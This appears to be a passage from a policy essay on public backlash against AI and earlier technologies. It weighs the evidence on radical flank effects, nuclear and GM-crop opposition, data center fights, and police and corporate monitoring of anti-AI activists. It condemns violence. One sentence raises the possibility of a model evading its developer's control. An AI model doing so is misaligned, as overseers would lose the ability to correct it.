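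The Los Angeles result conflicts less with Wasow's than it seems to. Across Los Angeles County, the shift was only 0.3 points, which implies that voters outside the basin moved the other way. People close to a riot may share the rioters' complaint or want to prevent another riot, as voters near the Swing riots apparently did when they backed electoral reform. People who only see a riot on television have less reason to do either. Ryan Enos, one of the Los Angeles researchers, warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's findings directly to the present, because the 1960s riots were far more destructive than recent unrest and came at a time of extreme racial tension.

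### Campaigns against governments

The best-known statistics on nonviolence come from a study of 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful campaigns do better because they attract more people and can win over some of their opponents. Compact cites a similar argument by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that power comes from people acting together and that people use violence when they lack power.

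Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as nonviolent if it was mainly so, but the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many of these campaigns included riots, arson or stone-throwing. The 53 percent is therefore not the success rate of purely peaceful movements. The comparison may also be unfair to violent campaigns, because people are more likely to take up arms against a regime that crushes every peaceful protest. The data cover only large campaigns, so they leave out peaceful movements that never grew.

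Chenoweth also tested the flank effect at this scale with Kurt Schock. Simpson and colleagues report that the two found no evidence that armed groups fighting alongside a mass nonviolent campaign helped or hurt it.

Attacks on civilians seem to achieve less than other kinds of violence. In 2006 the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. They had 42 policy objectives between them and achieved three, or 7 percent. The groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none. Abrahms thinks this is because people infer attackers' goals from their actions, so when they see civilians die, they conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever the stated demands. His list may understate how often terrorism works, since a group that had already won and disbanded would not be on it.

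Almost all of these groups wanted far more than a regulation or a canceled building project. Violence can sometimes achieve a narrow goal while the larger one fails. ETA's murders at Lemóniz, for example, probably helped to stop a reactor.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement over whether radical tactics "work" or "backfire" comes from measuring different outcomes. Disruption and violence nearly always bring attention and make people dislike whoever is responsible. Moderate groups sometimes gain a little, at least for a few weeks. Support for the policy the radicals want has fallen, stayed level or risen, depending on the study.

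Attention helps a cause more when the issue is not already well known. In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after a wave of mostly nonviolent protest, 48 percent did. Opponents of AI have much less to gain from attention, because most Americans had already told pollsters they were worried about AI before anyone attacked Altman's home.

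The kind of harm also matters. The evidence for a positive flank effect comes mostly from blockades and property damage. The British experiment is an exception because it included an injured guard, but reading about an injury at a fictional university is very different from watching news of a firebomb at a real family's house. The slight gains moderates made from traffic blockades therefore don't show that they would gain from an attempted murder.

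Finally, the public has to be able to tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab suspects that the positive effect works best in large movements where the difference between radicals and moderates is obvious. Most British adults have known Friends of the Earth for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI are small, have similar names and both forecast extinction. They have also split from each other, much like the groups in the American experiment where the moderates made no clear gain. A negative flank effect therefore seems more likely for them than for Friends of the Earth.

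### After the attack on Altman's home

None of these studies was about AI, and the evidence from 2026 is much thinner. Transformer reported that people who worked on AI or AI safety quickly condemned the firebombing, while many outsiders on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house shows a generational divide*, saw a difference between age groups. Posts like these show that some people approved, but not how many, since people who were horrified or indifferent had less reason to post a joke.

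General polls on political violence don't fill the gap. Montanaro (2025), in *Agreement that political violence may be necessary to right the country grows*, reported that 30 percent of Americans thought people might have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, up from 19 percent in April 2024. That question was not about AI, and experts told PolitiFact that answers to such questions can shift with recent news of violence.

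Opponents of AI regulation tried to connect the attack with their critics. Political Bytes (2026), a news roundup, reported that technology leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley quickly blamed anti-AI rhetoric. According to Fortune (2026), others blamed "doomers," a dismissive name for people who warn of extinction. One of the magazine's headlines described PauseAI and Stop AI as "facing questions after the attack," although both had condemned it. A negative flank effect would begin this way, but headlines don't show whether readers came to think worse of either group.

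Altman himself extended the blame to journalists. NonZero Newsletter notes that he called a critical New Yorker article about him "incendiary" and suggested that the attack might show "the power of words and narratives." Fortune reported that in the same blog post he said fear of AI was justified and called for new policy to help people through the economic transition.

Some commentators turned the blame back on the industry. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called the violence "morally wrong" and asked who had raised tensions in the first place. Zamost (2026), in *An Attack on Sam Altman Sends a Terrifying Message*, hoped the attack would change how technology leaders deal with the consequences of their success. Within a week, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI, according to Fortune. The attack did get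 powerful people to discuss the public's grievances. But a promise to communicate better commits a company to very little, and a company might make one if it thought it needed to fix only its image and not its product.

Public opinion about AI hardly changed after the attacks. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's September poll as in Pew's February poll, before the attacks. But the many other developments in AI during those seven months could have hidden a small effect in either direction. Because the polls asked about the technology, they also can't show whether people trusted PauseAI less after April, or whether a legislator found it harder to vote for regulation.

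Measuring that properly would take a panel like Social Change Lab's, with interviews from before the attack. If no pollster asked the right questions in early April, that baseline can't be collected now. Researchers could still prepare a panel for the next attack, or run an experiment in which people read accounts of AI campaigners that either include or omit a violent incident.

Local opposition to data centers offers a suggestive comparison. The shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis did not change his position. That same week, voters in a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis removed every incumbent on the council after it approved a data center, Fortune reported.

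## Whether backlash has made technologies safer

A backlash can win public support without making a technology less harmful. It can lead to stricter rules, as opponents usually hope, or delay the technology, giving regulators time to learn about it. It can also push people toward a substitute, which may be safer or more dangerous. Companies may move the work elsewhere. A loud dispute can draw attention to a visible danger while a worse one gets little.

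It is hard to tell which of these happened, because a technology that never spread has no accident record. People also rarely blame protesters for harm from whatever was used instead.

### Nuclear rules after accidents and after protest

Many of the most important nuclear safety rules followed accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a cable seal with a candle while checking for air leaks, and the fire disabled much of the emergency cooling. The American regulator later made plants protect their backup cables from fire. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and plans for evacuating nearby residents. Engineers found these faults by studying what had gone wrong, and protesters could not have discovered most of them.

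But opponents had already won some rules through courts and hearings. In 1971 a federal appeals court sided with environmental groups in Maryland and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to consider environmental damage properly before licensing a reactor. At hearings on emergency cooling the next year, critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the commission's experts and drew out some experts' doubts about its standards. The commission then tightened those standards. Comparable safety rules are hard to trace to the fighting at Brokdorf or the rocket attack on Superphénix.

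Opponents could also use a rule that an accident had produced. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant because its officials thought residents couldn't get away in time. The owner finished the plant but never ran it commercially.

### Deaths from Germany's phaseout

Closing a reactor removes the risk of an accident there, but other sources must replace its electricity. Germany extended the lives of its 17 reactors in 2010, then reversed course within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, amid huge demonstrations. It shut eight reactors that year and the last three in 2023. The accident determined the timing, but the German government would probably have reacted less drastically without four decades of protest, given that France kept its reactors.

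*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost of the reactor closures. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly power plant records, to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. A 2019 draft estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost a total of $12 billion a year. The published version lowers the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from deaths.

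Few people dispute that coal is deadlier than nuclear power. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher, told Grist that "everyone already knows" coal's social costs are probably higher. He thought the more important question was how large a role nuclear power should eventually play as the world gives up fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that the German debate had been mostly about prices and carbon, so air pollution had received too little attention.

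Other estimates of the death toll vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5,800 deaths in total, while WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000. WePlanet's figure for extra carbon dioxide is also about four times as high, at 950 million tonnes against 230 million, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how much extra coal Germany burned, and less about how deadly coal is. WePlanet's figures run to March 2026, but its main assumption is that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost nuclear output until 2023, which looks too high if imports replaced some of it.

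Defenders of the phaseout say that the comparison is misleading. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that emissions from German electricity fell while reactors closed, and calls the idea that Germany should have closed coal plants first "revisionist history." Emissions did fall, but they could have fallen further. Kharecha and Sato (2019) estimated what would have happened if Germany and Japan had cut coal and gas by as much as they cut nuclear power. Their estimate measures the harm a better policy could have prevented, which may be more than the harm the protesters' own policy caused.

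The best defense of the German antinuclear movement is probably that it also helped develop renewable power. The Greens grew partly out of antinuclear protest, and in 2000 they were in the government that introduced generous subsidies for renewables. German demand then helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. If the movement deserves even a small part of the credit for that, studies that look only at the phaseout include the movement's harms but omit its largest benefit.

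### Japan after Fukushima

Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima, and utilities burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied whether the higher prices caused deaths. They compared regions that had relied more on nuclear power, where prices rose more, with other regions. They found that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

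It is less certain whether the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. The 2019 version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, concluded that they had, and World Nuclear News reported this to the nuclear industry in *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues (2020) put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They said that higher prices had probably caused more deaths than this within four years, provided the cities they had studied were typical of the whole country. The abstract of the published article no longer includes the comparison.

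The study doesn't count deaths from the extra air pollution, so the shutdown could have been deadlier than the study estimates. But the pause also had some benefit. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and the new one required plants to meet stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power before they could restart.

If a disaster like Fukushima kills about 1,360 people, and closing Germany's reactors caused 1,100 deaths a year, the closures saved lives overall only if they prevented one such disaster every 15 months. With the lower estimate of 5,800 deaths over about 12 years, they would have had to prevent one every three years. No Western country has had accidents nearly that often. A worse accident could kill far more people, and deaths are not the only harm, since even Fukushima emptied whole towns. But Germany's phaseout very probably killed more people than it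 saved, at least before counting any benefit from cheaper solar power.

### Europe's freeze on modified crops

The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. Five governments, including France's, said in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Activists' destruction of GM crops was at most one reason for the halt. Mad cow disease had recently damaged public trust in food regulators, and supermarkets were dropping GM ingredients because customers didn't want them.

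The freeze led to stricter rules. Companies had to monitor their crops after approval, renew each approval after ten years and label food with more than 0.9 percent GM content. There is little sign that these rules prevented any illness. Americans ate GM food throughout the freeze without confirmed harm to their health, and a European Commission review of 130 research projects concluded in 2010 that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones.

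Tracing is still useful in case a harmful crop gets through. In 2000 a coalition of American campaign groups sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed because of doubts about allergies. Companies recalled the products, and regulators stopped approving crops for animals alone. Health officials found no evidence that StarLink had caused an allergic reaction, but the campaigners' test had exposed a flaw in the rules.

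Strict rules also affected who could afford to develop GM crops. An industry-funded survey in 2011 put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, including $35 million for regulatory tests and registration. The industry has an interest in a high figure, and an academic estimate from 2007 was lower, at roughly $6 million to $15 million for one type of maize. Even that is too much for most public institutes. A university working on a minor crop can't spread the cost over millions of hectares, as a seed company can with maize. Activists, many of whom opposed corporate control of seeds, thus helped to create a system that mainly large corporations could afford.

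The European rules also depend more on how breeders altered a plant than on what the plant does. A sunflower that tolerates weedkiller needs GM approval if scientists inserted a gene, but not if breeders got the same trait by exposing seeds to chemicals that cause mutations. Farmers might spray more weedkiller on either one. Some of the GM crops Europe kept out reduce spraying. A 2014 analysis of 147 studies, most of them about insect-resistant or weedkiller-tolerant crops, found that GM crops had cut pesticide use by 37 percent on average, with the largest cuts from insect-resistant ones.

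#### Golden Rice

The most serious charge against the movement concerns Golden Rice, which could prevent blindness and death among children who lack vitamin A. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that its delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. Their estimate assumes that farmers could have started growing it in the early 2000s. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists were not the main cause of the delay, because breeders still had no variety that yielded as well as the rice that farmers already grew. The destruction of the trial at Pili in 2013 delayed the work very little.

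Opponents had much more effect later, in court. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing, but in April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit after a petition by Greenpeace and local farmers' groups. How much harm this does depends on whether children get vitamin A from other sources. Between 2003 and 2008, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules, the share of young Filipino children who lacked vitamin A fell from about 40 percent to about 15 percent. But such programs miss some children, and the ruling removed a possible source of the vitamin for them without supplying another.

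### The vaccine revolt in Rio de Janeiro

Backlash has most clearly caused deaths where it blocked protection against a disease that was already spreading. On October 31, 1904, during a smallpox epidemic, Brazil made vaccination compulsory. Days later, a newspaper in Rio de Janeiro published draft regulations by the public health director, Oswaldo Cruz, that would have required a vaccination certificate to get a job, enroll in school or marry. Poor residents already distrusted the government, which was demolishing their tenements to build wide avenues and sending health inspectors into their homes.

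From November 10, crowds overturned streetcars, built barricades and fought the police for about a week. Some army officers and cadets tried to use the revolt to overthrow the president. About 30 people died. The government declared a state of siege, deported hundreds of people to the Amazon and dropped compulsory vaccination.

The rioters had won their immediate demand. In 1908 smallpox returned and killed more than 6,000 people in a city of less than a million. Residents then rushed to get the vaccine that many of them had refused.

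Many of those people might have died even under the new law, since Brazil had barely enforced its older vaccination laws and the vaccine remained available to anyone who wanted it. But the vaccine worked, and if the new law would have saved even one in 20 of the victims, dropping it led to about 300 deaths, ten times as many as the revolt did. The government deserves some of the blame for choosing such a threatening way to promote a good vaccine. Other public health work continued after the revolt, and Cruz's campaign against the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever ended that disease's epidemics in Rio within a few years.

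Opponents of compulsory vaccination did less harm in Leicester, England, which had another way to control smallpox. Tens of thousands of people marched there in 1885 after the authorities had prosecuted thousands of parents for not vaccinating their children. The town relied on reporting cases quickly, isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, though it still vaccinated hospital staff. It got through an epidemic in 1892 and 1893 with few deaths.

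### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried about creating a dangerous microbe, and they paused certain experiments in 1974. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued safety guidelines. On the day the guidelines came out, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Several Harvard scientists opposed the plan, and so did the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years.

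In July the council asked Harvard and MIT to halt the riskier experiments for three months, a period it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents who didn't work in the field, including a structural engineer, a nun who worked in a hospital and a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board spent about 100 hours on the question, much of it listening to scientists from both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra local conditions such as monitoring laboratory workers' health. The council made these recommendations law in February and also banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

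The dispute delayed some experiments by about seven months, but it also gave the city rules that could apply to private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind. In 1981, the council revised the law for biotechnology companies that wanted to open in Cambridge. Biogen moved in soon afterward, and the city became one of the world's main centers for the industry. Clear rules may have attracted companies by making another sudden halt less likely, though Harvard and MIT were surely the bigger attraction.

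It is hard to show that the rules prevented any infections. The research proved much safer than critics had feared, and the NIH soon began to relax its guidelines. Britain's worst laboratory accident of those years involved conventional virus research rather than recombinant DNA. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked upstairs. Still, the Cambridge rules were such a small burden that they would have been worth having even if the danger was small. Residents also had a real say in them, whereas people in Rio learned about theirs from a leaked draft.

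### Data centers that opponents have stopped

Opponents of AI have had most of their success against data centers. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 45 American projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was more than half of the large projects the firm began tracking in those months. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. Fortune reported that the number of opposition groups more than doubled that quarter, from 396 to 833. By the next count, it had grown by only ten.

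These totals combine cancellations with delays, so a project delayed by a few months counts the same as one that is cancelled. Another firm, Relae, counts only cancellations over community pushback. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 cancelled projects, worth $64 billion, in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments denied permission for seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

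On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures related to data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won every contest except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters in these contests sided against data centers. These voters are not a representative sample of the country, since citizens started more than half of the measures, presumably where feeling was strongest.

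Mahoney also overstates the results in the other places, writing that voters there banned data centers or halted every planned one. The measures varied, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville and Piqua banned data centers outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some votes in Illinois were advisory. A Wisconsin community will now require voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million.

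### Whether fewer data centers slow AI

Local opposition to data centers could plausibly slow the development of advanced AI. Training the most advanced models takes enormous sites, and few places have enough spare electricity for one. If opponents close off many of those places, companies will have to wait. The restrictions are also spreading beyond individual projects. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers in New York and a pause on grid connections in Texas. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers until 2031, although nobody had proposed one there.

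So far, though, the industry as a whole has kept growing. *Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) reports that construction spending reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Construction Dive (2026) found that the number of planned and operating American projects nearly tripled between March and August. Companies will never build some of the planned projects, and they may propose several sites when they need only one, so blocking a proposal doesn't always reduce computing power.

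Existing sites can also expand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded in October that Anthropic's Lake Mariner site had grown from 42 to 210 megawatts. The site is in New York, where the moratorium covers only new data centers.

Many data center projects would be late even without protests. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. It also gave typical building times of 12 to 18 months, so most projects that opponents blocked in 2026 would have opened in 2027 or 2028. It is therefore too early to see the full effect of the opposition.

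Even a real slowdown would make AI safer only if somebody used the time. The Cambridge council used its seven months to hear evidence and write rules, and Japan's new regulator used the shutdown to raise its standards. When a county turns down a data center, nobody has to do similar work. Governments might use the delay to negotiate a treaty or test models more thoroughly. But companies short of computing power might cut safety research before they cut the training of their next model, and better algorithms would let them do more with the chips they already have.

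### Whether AI moves elsewhere

Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers after Google proposed a $2 billion one in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. The moratorium can't stop the Hermantown project. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of the year, so developers evidently still expect to find places to build.

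Relocating a data center is harder than it used to be. Data Center Watch now finds opposition groups in every US state except Hawaii, and similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. But counts of blocked projects don't show where the computing power went. To find out, researchers would have to follow each developer for several years and see what it built instead.

Moving a data center matters most for pollution and noise, because these affect whoever lives nearby. Mahoney notes that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color, and traces the current opposition largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's company xAI. If towns with experienced organizers keep winning, developers may build where people have less power to refuse. Training the same model in Texas instead of Ohio makes little difference to extinction risk. But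 the risk could increase if companies moved the work abroad, as Limagrain did when it took its crop trials out of Europe, and outsiders couldn't inspect it there.

### Whether companies build AI more carefully

Local opposition is changing data centers. According to Data Center Watch, governments have used moratoriums to write rules on noise, water, electricity and environmental review, and some states have restricted the secrecy agreements that developers ask officials to sign. Operators are promoting cooling systems that use less water. These are safety improvements for people who live nearby, but none of the five attacks in the strict count is known to have produced one.

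Some of the changes could backfire. A company that can't get enough power from the grid may build its own gas-fired plant, which pollutes the air as Germany's coal plants did. Such plans often provoke more opposition, according to TechSpot.

Rules about data center buildings don't affect what the models do. A limit on generator noise, for example, won't show whether a model would evade its developer's control or help somebody make a weapon. People who can see a data center from the road still can't see a company shorten a safety test. Cambridge could set conditions on recombinant DNA research because the microbes its residents feared would have been in the city. A county that hosts a data center can't set conditions in the same way on a model that people use everywhere, and the developer can train its next model in another state.

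Local fights over data centers could still lead to national rules on AI itself, if enough politicians decide that ignoring the issue will lose them votes. A national law could, for example, require independent safety tests as a condition of running a large data center. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban on data centers in early 2026. But Data Center Watch sees limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections, and the measures that 30 state legislatures had introduced or adopted by the summer dealt with where data centers go and how much electricity and water they use.

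## How governments, companies and campaigners can respond

More sabotage over AI is likely in the coming year, and a killing is possible, so some precautions are justified. But very few people will attack anyone, and millions oppose AI lawfully. Treating all of them as suspects could create more anger than it prevents.

Lubrano proposes a response with four "pillars." Researchers and practitioners should first understand the attacks properly. Critical infrastructure should be able to absorb damage and recover, with no single point of failure. Businesses, universities and government agencies should assess threats to executives and researchers and share what they learn. The last pillar is balance, which means breaking up violent networks while engaging with lawful critics instead of policing them. He argues that people harmed by technology deserve a say in it, and that repressing them could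 produce more extremists.

The second pillar has wider benefits, as Lubrano touches on, because a power grid that recovers quickly from arson also recovers quickly from a storm or a hostile state's sabotage. Building such a grid doesn't require watching activists. The other two practical pillars are harder to reconcile with lawful dissent. If companies and police share intelligence about threats, they can easily end up sharing files on lawful critics too.

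### A police category for anti-tech extremism

In May 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, the agencies were turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists," and fusion centers had taken an interest in town halls and budget meetings.

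A category like this is useful. The Counter Extremism Project points out that counterterrorism systems mostly look for known organizations, flows of money or a defined ideology, and someone who attacks a data center may have none of these. A shared label might help a detective who finds a note at one councilor's house learn about a similar note in another state.

The label becomes a problem when it covers opinions. Tom's Hardware criticized the documents for putting different ideologies, ordinary concerns and even online trolling into one category. It quoted a New York bureau's warning that AI could set off large demonstrations within five years, and that these might turn into disorder and "anti-tech violent extremist activity." The warning goes from lawful protest to terrorism but includes no estimate of how likely each step is.

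A report from Philadelphia's fusion center has a similar problem. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it cited local internet users who criticized data centers for their environmental and economic effects, as well as users who talked about burning them down. The center knew of no plans against particular sites near the city, but still concluded that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting of AI data centers." Police defended such reports as a way to alert other agencies to potential threats. Talk of arson deserves police attention but complaints about water use don't, and including both in the same report encourages officers to see such complaints as a first step toward violence.

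An inspector could check whether the category is failing by reading a sample of the reports and counting how many describe preparation for a crime and how many describe only speech or attendance at a meeting.

### Narrow threat assessment

The alternative is to ask whether a particular person is moving toward violence, whatever they believe. Suppose instead that a program scans the posts of a million people who write angrily about AI, ten of whom would attack somebody. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, police would have about 10,000 names, and only about one in 1,100 would be an attacker.

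Now suppose police look only into 200 people whose friends, colleagues or online moderators reported something specific, and five of the ten attackers are among them. One in 40 of these people is dangerous, and detectives could interview them all. But they would miss five attackers instead of one. Narrow assessment means accepting that loss, because a list of 10,000 names is nearly useless and puts thousands of innocent people under suspicion.

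Narrow threat assessment works only if people who notice something report it. In 1999 the US Secret Service published a study of 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or come close to it, since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target beforehand, though many had told somebody else. Police who wait for a direct threat will therefore miss most attackers. Mass monitoring could make narrow assessment worse, because campaigners who expect the police to keep a file on them are less likely to call about a friend.

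The method also fails against someone like Kaczynski, who told nobody about his plans. It could fail to prevent an attack if the attacker's acquaintances were worried but didn't know whom to call, or called and heard nothing back, though that failure would be easier to avoid.

### Giving opponents a lawful way to win

In Tech Policy Press, Abrams argues against a response based only on national security. She wants intelligence agencies to concentrate on signs of violent intent, and police to avoid expanding surveillance and to apply the law equally to both parties' supporters. But most of her argument is about democratic control of the technology. Only 17 percent of Americans in 2025 trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, 31 percent trust it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15 percent trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. She thinks some people who trust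 neither the government nor the industry will see violence as the only answer.

In the short term, she wants politicians to respond to voters' demands. She notes that 14 states were considering moratoriums on data centers in June 2026 and thinks these could relieve some of the pressure. In the long term, she wants the government to separate itself from technology executives, whom voters, by two to one, consider too close to the Trump administration.

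The link between distrust of government and violence is plausible but unproven. As Abrams says, trust in government has been falling for decades, so the decline can't explain on its own why attacks on AI increased in 2026. The case for better regulation doesn't depend on this link, because giving residents a fair hearing is worthwhile even if it prevents no attacks.

The Counter Extremism Project makes more specific suggestions, including disclosure of a data center's energy and water needs, meaningful consultation, an accessible appeal, and a named person who is responsible when an AI system makes a harmful decision. These measures fail if they are only for show. Residents at Brokdorf came away from their hearings angrier. If an appeals board hears 50 cases and never changes a project, residents will reasonably conclude that their appeals never had a chance of succeeding.

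Governments also have to avoid rewarding attacks. If a council dropped a project the week after a shooting, the next attacker might conclude that shooting works. The council could avoid this by keeping to its announced timetable and giving reasons from the hearings. But it shouldn't reject a reasonable objection just because a violent person shares it, since that would let one gunman defeat everyone else's objection.

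### Protecting some people and endangering others

Better protection for one group can shift the risk to people who are less protected. Criminologists call this displacement, and the Counter Extremism Project warns that it may happen as executives become harder to target.

Displacement is common but not inevitable. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects and found that crime moved elsewhere in about a quarter of the cases they examined. About as often, crime also fell in nearby places that had no extra protection. Most of those projects dealt with ordinary crime, whose offenders differ from people committed to a cause. The evidence on terrorism is less encouraging. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings while other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

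Guarding executives may be unfair to other people if it shifts even some of the attacks onto them. If guards deterred ten attacks on executives but three of the attackers turned to local officials instead, there would be seven fewer attacks overall, but officials would face three more. The company would notice only that its executives were safer. Separate counts of threats and attacks against executives, staff, contractors and officials would show whether this was happening, but nobody keeps them.

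An AI company could pay to protect the officials who approve its buildings, but it would be giving something valuable to people who vote on its projects. A state fund would avoid that conflict of interest. Security guards are also overlooked. In September 2026, Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, wrote in The American Prospect that the guards at OpenAI and Anthropic had authorized a strike over stalled pay talks. Their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic told its staff that it was best to work from home.

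### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

Boguslaw wrote mainly about what he called a "pre-crime" system at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic did not answer his request for comment. In July, however, it had told The Wall Street Journal that it used a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying behavior over time and catch escalation early. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

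Finding several of the tracked people in police reports is weaker evidence for the system than it may seem. It would be impressive if the company was tracking 30 people, but would mean little if it was tracking 5,000. Being on the list also makes someone more likely to be reported.

Two Anthropic job postings describe how the company monitors threats. *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes one team that assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to staff, and another that follows the wider "threat picture," including wars, terrorism, crime and "activism." *Protective Intelligence Analyst* covers monitoring social media and dark web forums and using established threat assessment methods to sort through "persons of concern."

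Critics object most to listing activism alongside terrorism. The only detailed example of how Anthropic has monitored activists is fairly mild. A security manager recalled in an interview that an alert service, Samdesk, had given the company an hour's notice that a protest would start early, so an executive took another route and used a hotel's service entrance. Knowing when a march will block a street is ordinary security work, and it didn't require keeping files on individual protesters. But a colleague said the goal was to become "proactive and predictive and preventative," which would require judgments about individuals.

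Neither the statement nor the postings specify what puts a person on the list, how long they stay on it or whether lawful protest alone is ever enough. Anthropic could publish those rules without helping an attacker much, and could let an outside auditor check a sample of the files. If the auditor found people on the list who had only organized demonstrations, the critics would be right.

### When a company should call the police

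AI companies also see what people type into their products. According to Boguslaw, Anthropic reported a man to San Francisco police for telling Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." The man later told The San Francisco Standard that he was joking, and police did not arrest him.

Reporting him seems justified, since he had named a target and claimed to have a weapon. Anthropic's refusal to show police the messages, for which it cited its own policy, is harder to defend. Officers had to rely on the company's summary of a threat against the company. Withholding messages may generally protect users' privacy, but in this case it left the police unable to tell whether the threat was a bad joke or a real plan.

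Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, sympathized with Anthropic because a company that stays silent could face serious liability if a crime follows. He also expects companies to report too many people as public hatred of these companies grows.

OpenAI made the opposite mistake with a user whose violence had nothing to do with opposing AI. Mother Jones (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk and only banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Local police already knew of other worrying behavior, so a report might not have prevented the killings. Still, a company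 that sees only part of someone's life will find it hard to tell whether a risk is imminent.

Whatever threshold a company sets for reporting people to the police, it will report some who pose no threat and miss some who do. It can learn from these errors only if it records them. It could track how many of its reports the police find baseless, and how many of the people it decided not to report later hurt somebody.

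### What secrecy costs

Companies have good reasons to hide home addresses, travel plans and building layouts, none of which would help an outsider judge whether an AI model is safe. Test results and records of what a model did would help, but a company under threat may be tempted to withhold those too.

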